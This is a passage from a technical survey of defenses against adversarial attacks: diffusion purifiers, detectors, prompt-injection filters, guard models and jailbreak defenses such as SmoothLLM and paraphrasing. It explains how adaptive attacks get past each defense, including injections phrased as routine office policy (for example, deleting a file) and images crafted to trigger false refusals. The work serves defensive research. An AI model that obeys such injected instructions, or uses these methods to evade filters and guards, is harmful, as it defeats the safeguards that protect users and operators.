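Kang and colleagues kept the full process but stored only the picture at each step, recomputing the network's internal values one step at a time during the backward pass. This kept memory use almost constant up to 1,000 steps. They also added a second goal to the attack: pushing each partly denoised picture away from the noisy picture at the same stage. Li and colleagues then used full gradients with 200 updates and 20 noise draws per update, without the second goal.

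The table gives the accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in each comparison.

| Evaluation | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, shorter stand-in | 74.38% (adjoint) | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, smaller classifier | 70.64% (adjoint) | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues, larger classifier | 71.29% (adjoint) | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues, full gradients | 51.13% (stand-in) | 45.83% |
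| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | 62.11% (Liu and colleagues) | 48.05% |

The new figures are all between 45% and 49%. With test sets of 256 or 512 images, differences of two or three points mean little. Li and colleagues also doubled the number of updates and, separately, the number of noise draws, and neither change lowered accuracy further. The estimate depended on how the researchers counted a success, even though it looked stable.

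### Counting failures over repeated purifications

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the classifier can label the same attack image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most evaluations purified each finished attack image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that testing an image only once understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits it.

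Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier mislabeled any of the ten results. Accuracy fell to 17.19%, and to 10.16% when they used DiffHammer's attack with corrected gradients. Ten attempts might be a fair limit for a login system that blocks repeated failures, but someone attacking a spam filter can often keep trying.

The defender can also purify an image several times and take a majority vote. An image that fools the system on, say, 20% of runs would then almost never succeed. With ten purifications per vote, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 39.45%, up from 17.19%, but this took ten times the computation.

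Kassis and colleagues also argue that these attacks steer the diffusion model itself, so that it produces pictures the classifier gets wrong. Earlier researchers had often treated the purifier as a fixed filter that an attack must get past. In their proof, Kassis and colleagues write the denoising network's weights as functions of the submitted image and describe the attacker as optimising them. The weights actually stay fixed, but the attacker changes the picture that the network receives at each step, and therefore every estimate of the noise. The argument would apply to any differentiable purifier, so it establishes that the attacker has influence, but only experiments can show how much.

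One of their experiments fits this account well. If accurate gradients steer the diffusion model, an attack shouldn't need an extra objective like DiffAttack's. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack and the plain attack both left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy under majority vote. On ImageNet with one classifier, DiffAttack did worse than the plain attack, leaving accuracy at 42.21% rather than 32.81%. Most of DiffAttack's original success therefore probably came from its better gradients.

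The original evaluation of MimicDiffusion missed a way for attackers to influence its output. This purifier generates a picture from pure noise, using the submitted image only to guide each denoising step towards something similar. Its inventors reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack. But the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker must differentiate it a second time, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original attack had no working gradient path back to the input. When Kassis and colleagues restored that path, accuracy fell to 2.73% if one misclassification among 128 purifications counted as a failure, and to 25.78% under majority vote.

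They finally tried smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels, which noise masks less well than sharp changes to single pixels. This attack left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under majority vote. However, it replaces the 8/255 limit with a limit on perceived difference, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. *TARO* (2026) reports that the same attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while two newer purifiers that optimise the image as they clean it kept substantially more accuracy. That test used only 64 images, over three trials.

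### How much comes from randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attack images further from the clean originals, although removing the perturbations should have brought them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. The purified images also scored as less similar to the originals on a measure of visual structure.

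Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own noise, which changed the output about 170 times as much as varying the input within the attacker's limit did. To separate the two effects, Liu and Wei fixed the noise and let the attacker use the same noise as the defender. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

They trace the remaining robustness to compression. With the noise fixed, a set of nearby images with a radius of 1.00 shrank to a radius of 0.24 after purification. A perturbation that shrinks in this way is less likely to carry the image over the classifier's decision boundary. More noising steps brought more compression and more robustness:

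| Noising steps | Share of the input difference that remains | Accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |

The other 48 points on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. Liu and Wei attribute them to gradient masking, in which randomness keeps the attacker from finding perturbations that exist. An attack computed for one noise draw had a correlation of 0.08 with the best attack for another, and averaging over draws raised this to 0.17. But a deployed purifier draws its noise after the attacker submits the image, so an attacker with one attempt faces a harder problem than one who knows the noise in advance. Part of the gap also comes from weak attacks. Averaging over draws lowered Liu and Wei's figure for fresh noise to 59.3%, and Li and colleagues had already reached 45.83%.

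In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how different purifiers change a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression left it nearly intact, while diffusion purifiers made large, structured changes. This difference helps explain why BPDA fails against diffusion purifiers. Its identity approximation needs the output to stay close to the input, so the gradient ignores those changes and points the attacker in the wrong direction.

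In the same study, the attacker had no access to DiffPure and computed attacks on a stand-in, a different diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. On ImageNet-style photographs, with changes of up to 4/255, these attacks succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time when they used gradients through the stand-in, compared with 15.8% when they used the identity approximation. Ordinary attacks that ignored purification succeeded 6.0% of the time. As with MagNet's autoencoders, keeping the exact purifier secret gave limited protection, although the attacker knew the classifier behind it.

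### Purifiers on web pages seen by AI agents

An AI agent that shops online may work from an image of a web page, and whoever supplies a product photo controls part of that image. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) built test pages with five product cards and asked an agent to pick a named product. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value to make the agent choose it. Changes of this size are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

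The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly against two attackers. One knew the agent's model but not the defense. The other knew both and optimised the photo through the defense on the same page.

| Defense | Pages | Attacker unaware of defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
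| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The last five rows are diffusion purifiers. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that the agent's model attends to, SSNI estimates a suitable noise level from each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image's features stop changing much. The first three diffusion purifiers clearly did better than JPEG compression and plain noise, and the strongest lost less than nine points to the adaptive attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary version.

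Lin and colleagues treat the accuracy figures for diffusion purifiers under adaptive attack as upper bounds because the attack ran for only 60 updates. When they extended it to 180 updates and added a restart on a sample of 20 pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for the purifier with a fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95% for Divide-and-Conquer. They did not run this check on the version that kept 80.8%.

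SSNI did poorly because it lets the attacker's image determine how strongly that image is cleaned. The attacker used smooth changes that looked like ordinary picture content, so SSNI's estimated noise level rose by only about 1% on the altered photo. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy on the full set of 60 pages, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. The attacker can't influence the fixed level but can still influence the purified picture.

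### What survives, and what would guarantee it

Diffusion purification has kept some of its protection against every attack so far. DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy with majority voting and perturbations of up to 8/255, and 23.7% when the attacker knew its noise. Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to turn noisy attack images back into clean ones, which raised robust accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure.

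Purifiers that use no randomness provide the best evidence that randomness is not the whole explanation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Some of these networks are designed only to stay close to the original. Others are also designed to look realistic, so they fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has discarded the real detail. Two of them let the user set the level of realism, which allows a direct comparison within each network. On ImageNet at 8/255, under the strongest attack tried, raising the level of realism increased accuracy from 8.6% to 21.2% with one network and from 12.2% to 21.1% with the other. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 0.24%.

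Räber and colleagues attacked these purifiers with true gradients, with the identity approximation and with a network trained to imitate the purifier. On the second of the two adjustable networks, they used only true gradients. They conclude that realism makes the purifiers harder to attack and that gradient masking is not the reason. The comparison supports the claim that realism helps, but the attacks still succeeded on nearly four images in five, and most ran for only 10 updates. Räber and colleagues themselves criticise Lee and Kim for testing an improved purifier only with the attack that had defeated the previous one.

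All these accuracy figures depend on which attacks researchers have tried. A guarantee against every attack would require a limit on the attacker's influence. The noising step can provide one because every later step uses only the noisy image. Suppose the probability of any event differed by at most 5 percentage points between the noisy versions of a clean image and an attack image. Then the attack could not raise any label's probability by more than 5 points, however the denoiser and classifier behaved. Randomized smoothing uses this kind of reasoning to prove robustness to small perturbations.

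DiffPure's noise is far too weak to give that guarantee for changes of up to 8/255. With 100 noising steps, the guarantee would cover only changes about 80 times smaller, or a tenth of one brightness level, which an 8-bit image cannot record. Covering changes of up to 8/255 would take about 800 of the 1,000 noising steps. By then the image has less than 4% of its original strength, and the denoiser would have to generate most of what the classifier receives.

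## Detectors that screen inputs

A purifier has to turn an attack image back into one that the classifier labels correctly. A detector seems to have an easier job, because it only has to flag the input for rejection. Each input x goes to both the target model f and the detector D, and the pipeline uses f's output only if D's score is below a threshold. An attacker therefore needs an input that f misclassifies and D scores below the threshold.

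A detector computes its verdict from the attacker's input, so the attacker can always influence that verdict. The defense therefore depends entirely on the assumption that whatever makes an input fool the target model also leaves a trace that the attacker cannot remove without spoiling the attack. If so, inputs that fool both the model and the detector don't exist within the attacker's limits, or are very hard to find.

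### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that seven papers had recently proposed. Three of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell attack images from ordinary ones. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, and two relied on blurring the image or adding randomness to the classifier. The study considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

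- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector.

Attackers with perfect knowledge got past all ten detectors. Even against attackers with zero knowledge, six did much worse than their inventors had believed. One of these six examined the classifier's intermediate layers and caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods. Against a stronger method, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacks and flagged 28% of clean images.

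Some detectors relied on a real difference between adversarial and clean images, but the difference was specific to the dataset. In MNIST, the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Attacks tended to make them slightly positive, which principal component analysis could detect. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border. Even on MNIST, attackers could evade the detector by confining their changes to the main principal components.

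Another detector used the values in the classifier's last hidden layer to estimate how typical an image was of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, attack images scored as more typical than the originals 80% of the time.

### Attacking the classifier and detector as one network

Grosse and colleagues (2017) built detection into the classifier. They trained a classifier, generated attack images against it, and then trained a new classifier with one extra class for those images. For MNIST, the classes are the ten digits and "adversarial".

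When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, it caught 98.5% of attacks from an attacker unaware of it, and it labeled half of the rest correctly. They then ran the same attack method directly on the new classifier, where "adversarial" is one more label for the attack to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean distance between the attack images and the originals rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

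A similar defense, by Gong and colleagues, keeps the detector as a separate network. To attack both networks together, Carlini and Wagner combined their outputs into a single function G. Let F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's raw score for class i, with N classes in all, and let D(x) be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it considers x an attack. Then

G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes, and

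G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ for the extra "adversarial" class.

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If D(x) = 0.5, the extra class scores 12, so G returns the extra class. If D(x) = −0.5, the extra class scores only 4, so G returns the classifier's label. G therefore returns an ordinary label only when the detector accepts the image, so any image that makes G return the attacker's chosen label has fooled both networks.

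The attacker can now treat G as an ordinary classifier and search for an image x′ close to the original x:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(0, highest other score − score of the chosen label).

The other scores include the one for the "adversarial" class, so the second term reaches zero only when the image passes the detector as well. This attack also succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

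Keeping the parameters secret helped very little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of Grosse and colleagues' defense on each half, and computed attacks on the first copy. These attacks fooled the second copy 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector, and the average distance rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

The detector that held up best used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the classifier. It ran the classifier 30 times on each image and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 75% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When an attack used a combined function like G, the detector still caught 60% of the images.

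Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the function they were optimising. The variation score was based on probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked. They instead searched for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the classifier would all give the same wrong label, since such an image also produces little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed changes nearly twice as large on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where people still couldn't see them. They considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

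### Attacks that waste their effort

The usual way to attack a detector is to minimise L(x) + λ·D(x), where L is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label and D is low when the detector accepts the input. The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too high, the search produces images that easily pass the detector but are still classified correctly. If it is too low, the images fool the classifier but the detector catches them. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste. It can make a weak detector look strong, because the attack uses up the change it is allowed to make to the image on a condition it has already met.

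Their attack works on one condition at a time. While the classifier is still giving the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, the attack lowers L, and once the classifier gives the chosen label, it lowers D. Progress on one goal can undo progress on the other, so each step also leaves out the part that would affect the other goal. When lowering L, for example, the attack moves against

∇L − (∇L·∇D / ‖∇D‖²) ∇D.

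This direction is at right angles to ∇D, so a small step along it barely changes the detector's score.

Bryniarski and colleagues used this method on four detectors published between 2019 and 2021 that nobody had defeated. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% in every case, while the detector did worse than random guessing. One of the four, the Honeypot defense, plants weaknesses in the classifier during training so that attacks drift towards patterns the detector recognises. Its inventors had reported that attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. Under the same limit on changes to the image, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time when the detector was set to flag 5% of clean images, and 93% of the time when it was set to flag half of them, which is too many for practical use.

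### Rebuilding an image from its predicted label

MagNet's detectors measured how badly an autoencoder reproduced an image, mostly without regard to the label the classifier gave it. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) made the reconstruction depend on that label. This is a more promising way to detect attacks, because a successful attack necessarily creates a mismatch between an image and its label.

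They used a capsule network, in which neurons work in groups called capsules. The final layer has one capsule for each class. The capsule's output is a list of numbers whose overall size gives the network's confidence in that class, while the individual values describe details such as the object's pose. A second network then rebuilds the image from the winning capsule alone. If an attack makes the network label a 6 as a 1, the rebuilt picture looks more like a 1 and no longer matches the submitted 6. The detector flags the image if

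‖r(v) − x‖ > θ,

where v is the winning capsule's output and r(v) is the rebuilt picture. Frosst and colleagues set θ so that the detector flagged 5% of clean images.

The attacker can also compute this distance and look for an image that gets the wrong label but still matches its reconstruction. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) developed such an attack on their own defense in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Each round takes one step towards a wrong label and another towards a smaller reconstruction error.

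They stressed that this adaptive attack fooled the classifier less often than an ordinary one. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label on MNIST, the rate fell from 86% to 51%. But an attacker also has to evade the detector, which caught every ordinary attack, while 34% of the adaptive attacks both fooled the classifier and went undetected.

Qin and colleagues also argued that many of the undetected images were not really adversarial. When they altered photographs of house numbers to make the classifier label them 0, many of the results looked like zeros. If a person would also read the altered image as a 0, the classifier has arguably given the right answer. The limit ε is meant to keep the original label correct, but may not always do so.

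In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), most of the same team tested this idea on people and added two checks to the detector. One flags an image if another class's capsule reconstructs it better than the winning class's capsule does. The other feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and flags the image if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, 28.9% of adaptive attacks fooled the classifier undetected, compared with about 98% for two other recent detectors.

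In the human study, five people labeled each of 1,500 images of house numbers. In one condition, the attacker did not know the network's parameters and computed attacks on a substitute. People read 69.7% of the undetected attacks from this condition as the attacker's target digit, compared with 14.3% of successful attacks on a standard network. This is good evidence that the defense forces some attackers to change what an image shows. However, the effect was weaker for attackers who knew the parameters, and attack images on CIFAR-10 did not reliably resemble the target class.

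The original detector performed poorly against a later attack. A capsule network computes its answer through routing, a repeated calculation that weighs "votes" from lower-level capsules. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing was hiding useful gradients, so they skipped it and attacked the average of the votes. The table shows how often attacks seeking any wrong label fooled the classifier without being detected.

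| Images | Qin and colleagues' attack | Gu and colleagues' rerun of it | Attack on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 75.5% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

Each team trained its own networks, so the last two columns give the fairest comparison. Gu and colleagues agreed that some undetected images had turned into the target class, and they saw no obvious visual difference between images from the two attacks. The argument about resemblance therefore partly holds, but on house numbers the detector stopped almost nothing. Gu and colleagues attacked only the single-threshold detector, not the version with three checks.

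### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, which partly explains why detectors have repeatedly failed.

Here a detector means a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. Rejecting an attack counts as a success, but rejecting the clean image does not. From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects:

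1. Run the detector on the submitted image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label it gives that image.

This classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x. If the attacker submits an image x̂ within ε/2 of x, any image x′ found in the second step is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts x′, it must give the label y. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂.

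Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The result also works in reverse, since a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. Being allowed to reject inputs therefore lets a defense withstand attacks about twice as large.

The second step requires a vast amount of computation. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four brightness levels in either direction, which gives nine options for each of 3,072 values, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient-based search would be much faster but could miss the accepted images. The construction needs no extra training data, though, because it uses the existing detector and does all its additional work after training.

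Tramèr argues that this makes the result useful for checking claims about detectors. Researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computation, and some evidence suggests that classifiers need more training data instead. So if a detector's claimed results imply a classifier more robust than any yet built, even an impractically slow one, they deserve the same suspicion as a claim to have built that classifier.

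Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 came with claims of this kind, and most of these papers had tested only static attacks. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of Euclidean length up to 2.9. If true, this implies that a classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit, which would let an attacker simply replace the image.

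A claim can pass this check and still be false. One of the two detectors that passed was a statistical test by Roth and colleagues, which had reportedly caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues note that a later adaptive attack cut the detection rate to less than 2%.

The factor of two also appears in defenses with mathematical guarantees, which no future attack can overturn. The best guaranteed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier at ε = 4/255, and a detector with such a guarantee reached 37% at 8/255. But the proof requires a consistent measure of distance between inputs. It does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, and it does not apply directly to prompts, which have no counterpart to ε.

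### Injections that read like office email

Text detectors face a different difficulty, because a successful attack may contain no unusual features. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that screen for prompt injections. Three of them, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are fairly small language classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial service from Google. Their automated search for attacks received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt.

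The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human contestants also produced hundreds of successful injections against the four filters. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, and neither told the agent to ignore its user nor mentioned anything dangerous. One presented deleting a file as a record-keeping step that company policy required whenever someone moved a meeting. Real companies have rules like this, and an assistant that manages a calendar may need to follow them.

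Whether such a note is an attack depends on who wrote it, whether the policy exists and what the user wants, none of which a filter can determine from the wording. If a manager and a stranger send exactly the same note, a filter that receives only the text can't block the stranger's without also blocking the manager's. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters cannot catch these injections without many more false alarms, and the filters in the study already raised more false alarms than the other defenses.

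When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of injections while flagging 1% of ordinary emails. Out of a million emails, it would catch 90 of the 100 injections and flag about 10,000 harmless messages, which is more than 100 false alarms for every attack caught. A single accuracy figure can hide this problem, so Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags only 1% of clean inputs.

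### Triggering false alarms on purpose

Attackers can also use a detector to block other people's legitimate requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that screen an image together with a user's text before passing them to another model. In their scenario, the attacker makes tiny changes to harmless photographs of, say, pets or landscapes and posts them online. When someone else downloads one and asks an AI service to edit or describe it, the guard model wrongly classifies the request as unsafe and rejects it.

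The attacker doesn't know what the user will type, so optimising the photograph against a list of sample prompts works poorly. Shi and colleagues instead changed the photograph so that the guard model's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, produced numbers similar to those for unsafe images. They used a varied collection of unsafe images because imitating only one tended to copy its peculiarities.

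The altered photographs triggered false alarms 78% to 84% of the time on four guard models when simulated users wrote the requests. The attacker could also steer the guard model towards a particular accusation, such as violence or sexual content. The attack requires the guard model's weights, but these are public for some widely used models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision.

A stricter detector threshold makes it harder to get an attack through, but a smaller change is then enough to get a harmless image rejected. Shi and colleagues warn that users frustrated by repeated false alarms may switch the guard model off.

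### Using detectors against unsophisticated attacks

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful part of a broader defense. A developer can add one without changing the target model, and it can stop some attackers who make little effort, such as someone who pastes in a published jailbreak. Grosse and colleagues' detector, for example, caught nearly all attacks on MNIST by attackers who were unaware of it.

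That benefit is not guaranteed either. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of detector had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks made without knowledge of it. A developer therefore needs to measure both rates on realistic inputs before relying on a detector even for this limited purpose. Trusting an input more because it passed is also risky. If an agent may delete files only after a filter has approved the email it is reading, an attacker who can get past the filter can delete files too.

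## Rewriting prompts and inferring them back from responses

Attacks that read like ordinary text are hard for a filter to detect. Some defenses instead rewrite the prompt before sending it to the target model, much as a purifier cleans an image. These defenses rely on the assumption that a jailbreak depends on its exact wording, and that rewriting the prompt therefore removes whatever made the model comply.

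Whether this is true depends on the attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, described earlier, appends a suffix of seemingly random tokens to a harmful request, and changing a few of those tokens usually makes the attack fail. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a language model writes a readable prompt and revises it based on the target model's responses. Its prompts often place the request within a role or a story, which a paraphrase can preserve.

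### Paraphrasing and retokenization

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt and sent the target model only the paraphrase. They tested this on three small open models, using harmful requests with a gradient-optimised suffix. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how often the model complied with the same requests without the suffix.

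| Target model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. A paraphrase keeps the harmful request, so the defense works only if the target model would refuse that request without the suffix. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix, so paraphrasing helped little. The small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. Paraphrasing also made responses to ordinary instructions 10% to 15% worse.

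The paraphraser is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can target it too. Jain and colleagues describe a two-stage attack in which the attacker finds a string that breaks the target model, then searches for an input that makes the paraphraser output that string. An attacker who succeeds controls exactly what the target model receives, even though the defender's software wrote it. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it return a chosen ten-token attack string in full. The search needed the paraphraser's weights, and they expected it to be much harder without access to the weights. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) adapted the two-stage method to agents that paraphrase text they receive from tools.

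Retokenization is a milder change. A tokenizer normally builds tokens by merging short pieces of text into longer ones. Retokenization skips a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". This disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen sequence of tokens without changing the characters. When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the merges, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that had no attack suffix, up from 6%, possibly because it had learned in training to refuse only normally tokenized requests.

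They then tried a suffix made of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves few merges to skip. It did worse than the original suffix on Vicuna. However, they had optimised it without retokenization, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who searches for suffixes that work under many random tokenizations.

Jain and colleagues thought white-box robustness was too strict a standard for language models. Companies often keep their models' parameters secret, and attacks on text take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. A defense that makes the search take even more computation may therefore be worth having. They left open whether better search methods would appear. Many of the later attacks by Nasr and colleagues needed no gradients.

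### Random character changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in an attack suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. They built a defense on this fragility:

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each.
2. The target model responds to every copy.
3. A judge, such as a keyword check or another language model, decides whether each response is a jailbreak.
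4. The majority wins, and the user receives one of the responses on the winning side.

As with noise added to an image, the random changes are attacker-independent but the altered prompts are not.

SmoothLLM comes with a guarantee, which rests on an assumption called k-instability. It states that an attack always fails if k or more characters of its suffix change, and always works if fewer do. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The vote then stops the attack with probability

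Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The prompts that Robey and colleagues used against Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. A vote over ten copies then makes the more likely outcome nearly certain. If k is 8, α is about 78% and the vote stops the attack 99% of the time, but if k is 12, α is about 9% and the vote stops it less than 0.1% of the time.

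The attacker's prompt, not the defender, determines k, so the attacker can look for a prompt with a higher k. A readable prompt may not have a useful k, because language models cope well with typing errors, and changes heavy enough to hide a harmful request would also make ordinary requests unreadable.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna and concluded that it rarely holds. The attack success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters. In one of their fitted curves, the rate was still about 10% after ten changes and levelled off at about 4%. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that after k or more changes the attack works with probability at most ε, and derived a new guarantee from it.

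This is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate ε from existing attacks, and failures may cluster on particular prompts. If one prompt in ten survives every change and the other nine survive none, the average survival rate is only 10%, but a vote over any number of copies lets that one prompt through every time. An attacker can also exceed the estimate by selecting prompts that resist character changes.

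Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in that averages over changes to tokens instead of characters. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, but as with image purifiers, the failure may reflect a poor stand-in. Their results for PAIR are more informative, since its prompts do not depend on odd characters. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also makes models less accurate for ordinary users. With 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

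### Translating a prompt there and back

Round-trip translation sends the prompt through one or more other languages and back. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) designed the version in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* specifically for readable attacks like PAIR. Such attacks often replace a sensitive term with a vague or unusual one, and translation tends to bring back the common word. For example, "driving while under the influence" may return as "drunk driving", which a target model recognises more easily. The translated prompts contained almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words.

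The defense used Google Translate. Against PAIR prompts written for Vicuna, one intermediate language reduced attack success from 98% to 52%, and three non-Indo-European languages reduced it to 26%. But translation also loses details that matter. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school mathematics problems in their original wording and 357 after translation.

These attacks were static, meaning they were fixed before the translation step was applied. Anyone can use Google Translate, so an attacker can run candidate prompts through the same languages and submit only those that still work. *Lost In Translation* (2023) had already found that round-trip translation made six earlier attacks on language models 66% less effective on average, but that an attack that took the translation into account could get past it.

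### Attacks that depend on meaning

Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so even a perfect paraphraser gives no protection against a prompt that works because of its meaning. Similarly, a perfect Defense-GAN would have let through attack images made by its own generator.

Real rewriters can still stop some of these attacks by dropping a detail the attack needs, making the harmful request more obvious, or refusing to rewrite it. But preserving meaning doesn't guarantee any of these effects, and an attacker can search for prompts that avoid them.

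Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *One Model Transfer to All*. They compared meaningless suffixes with fluent rewordings of harmful requests. They selected the rewordings for surviving SmoothLLM's random changes and required them to stay close in meaning to the original requests. The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Attack | Defense | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Guanaco |
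|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix | None | 71.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
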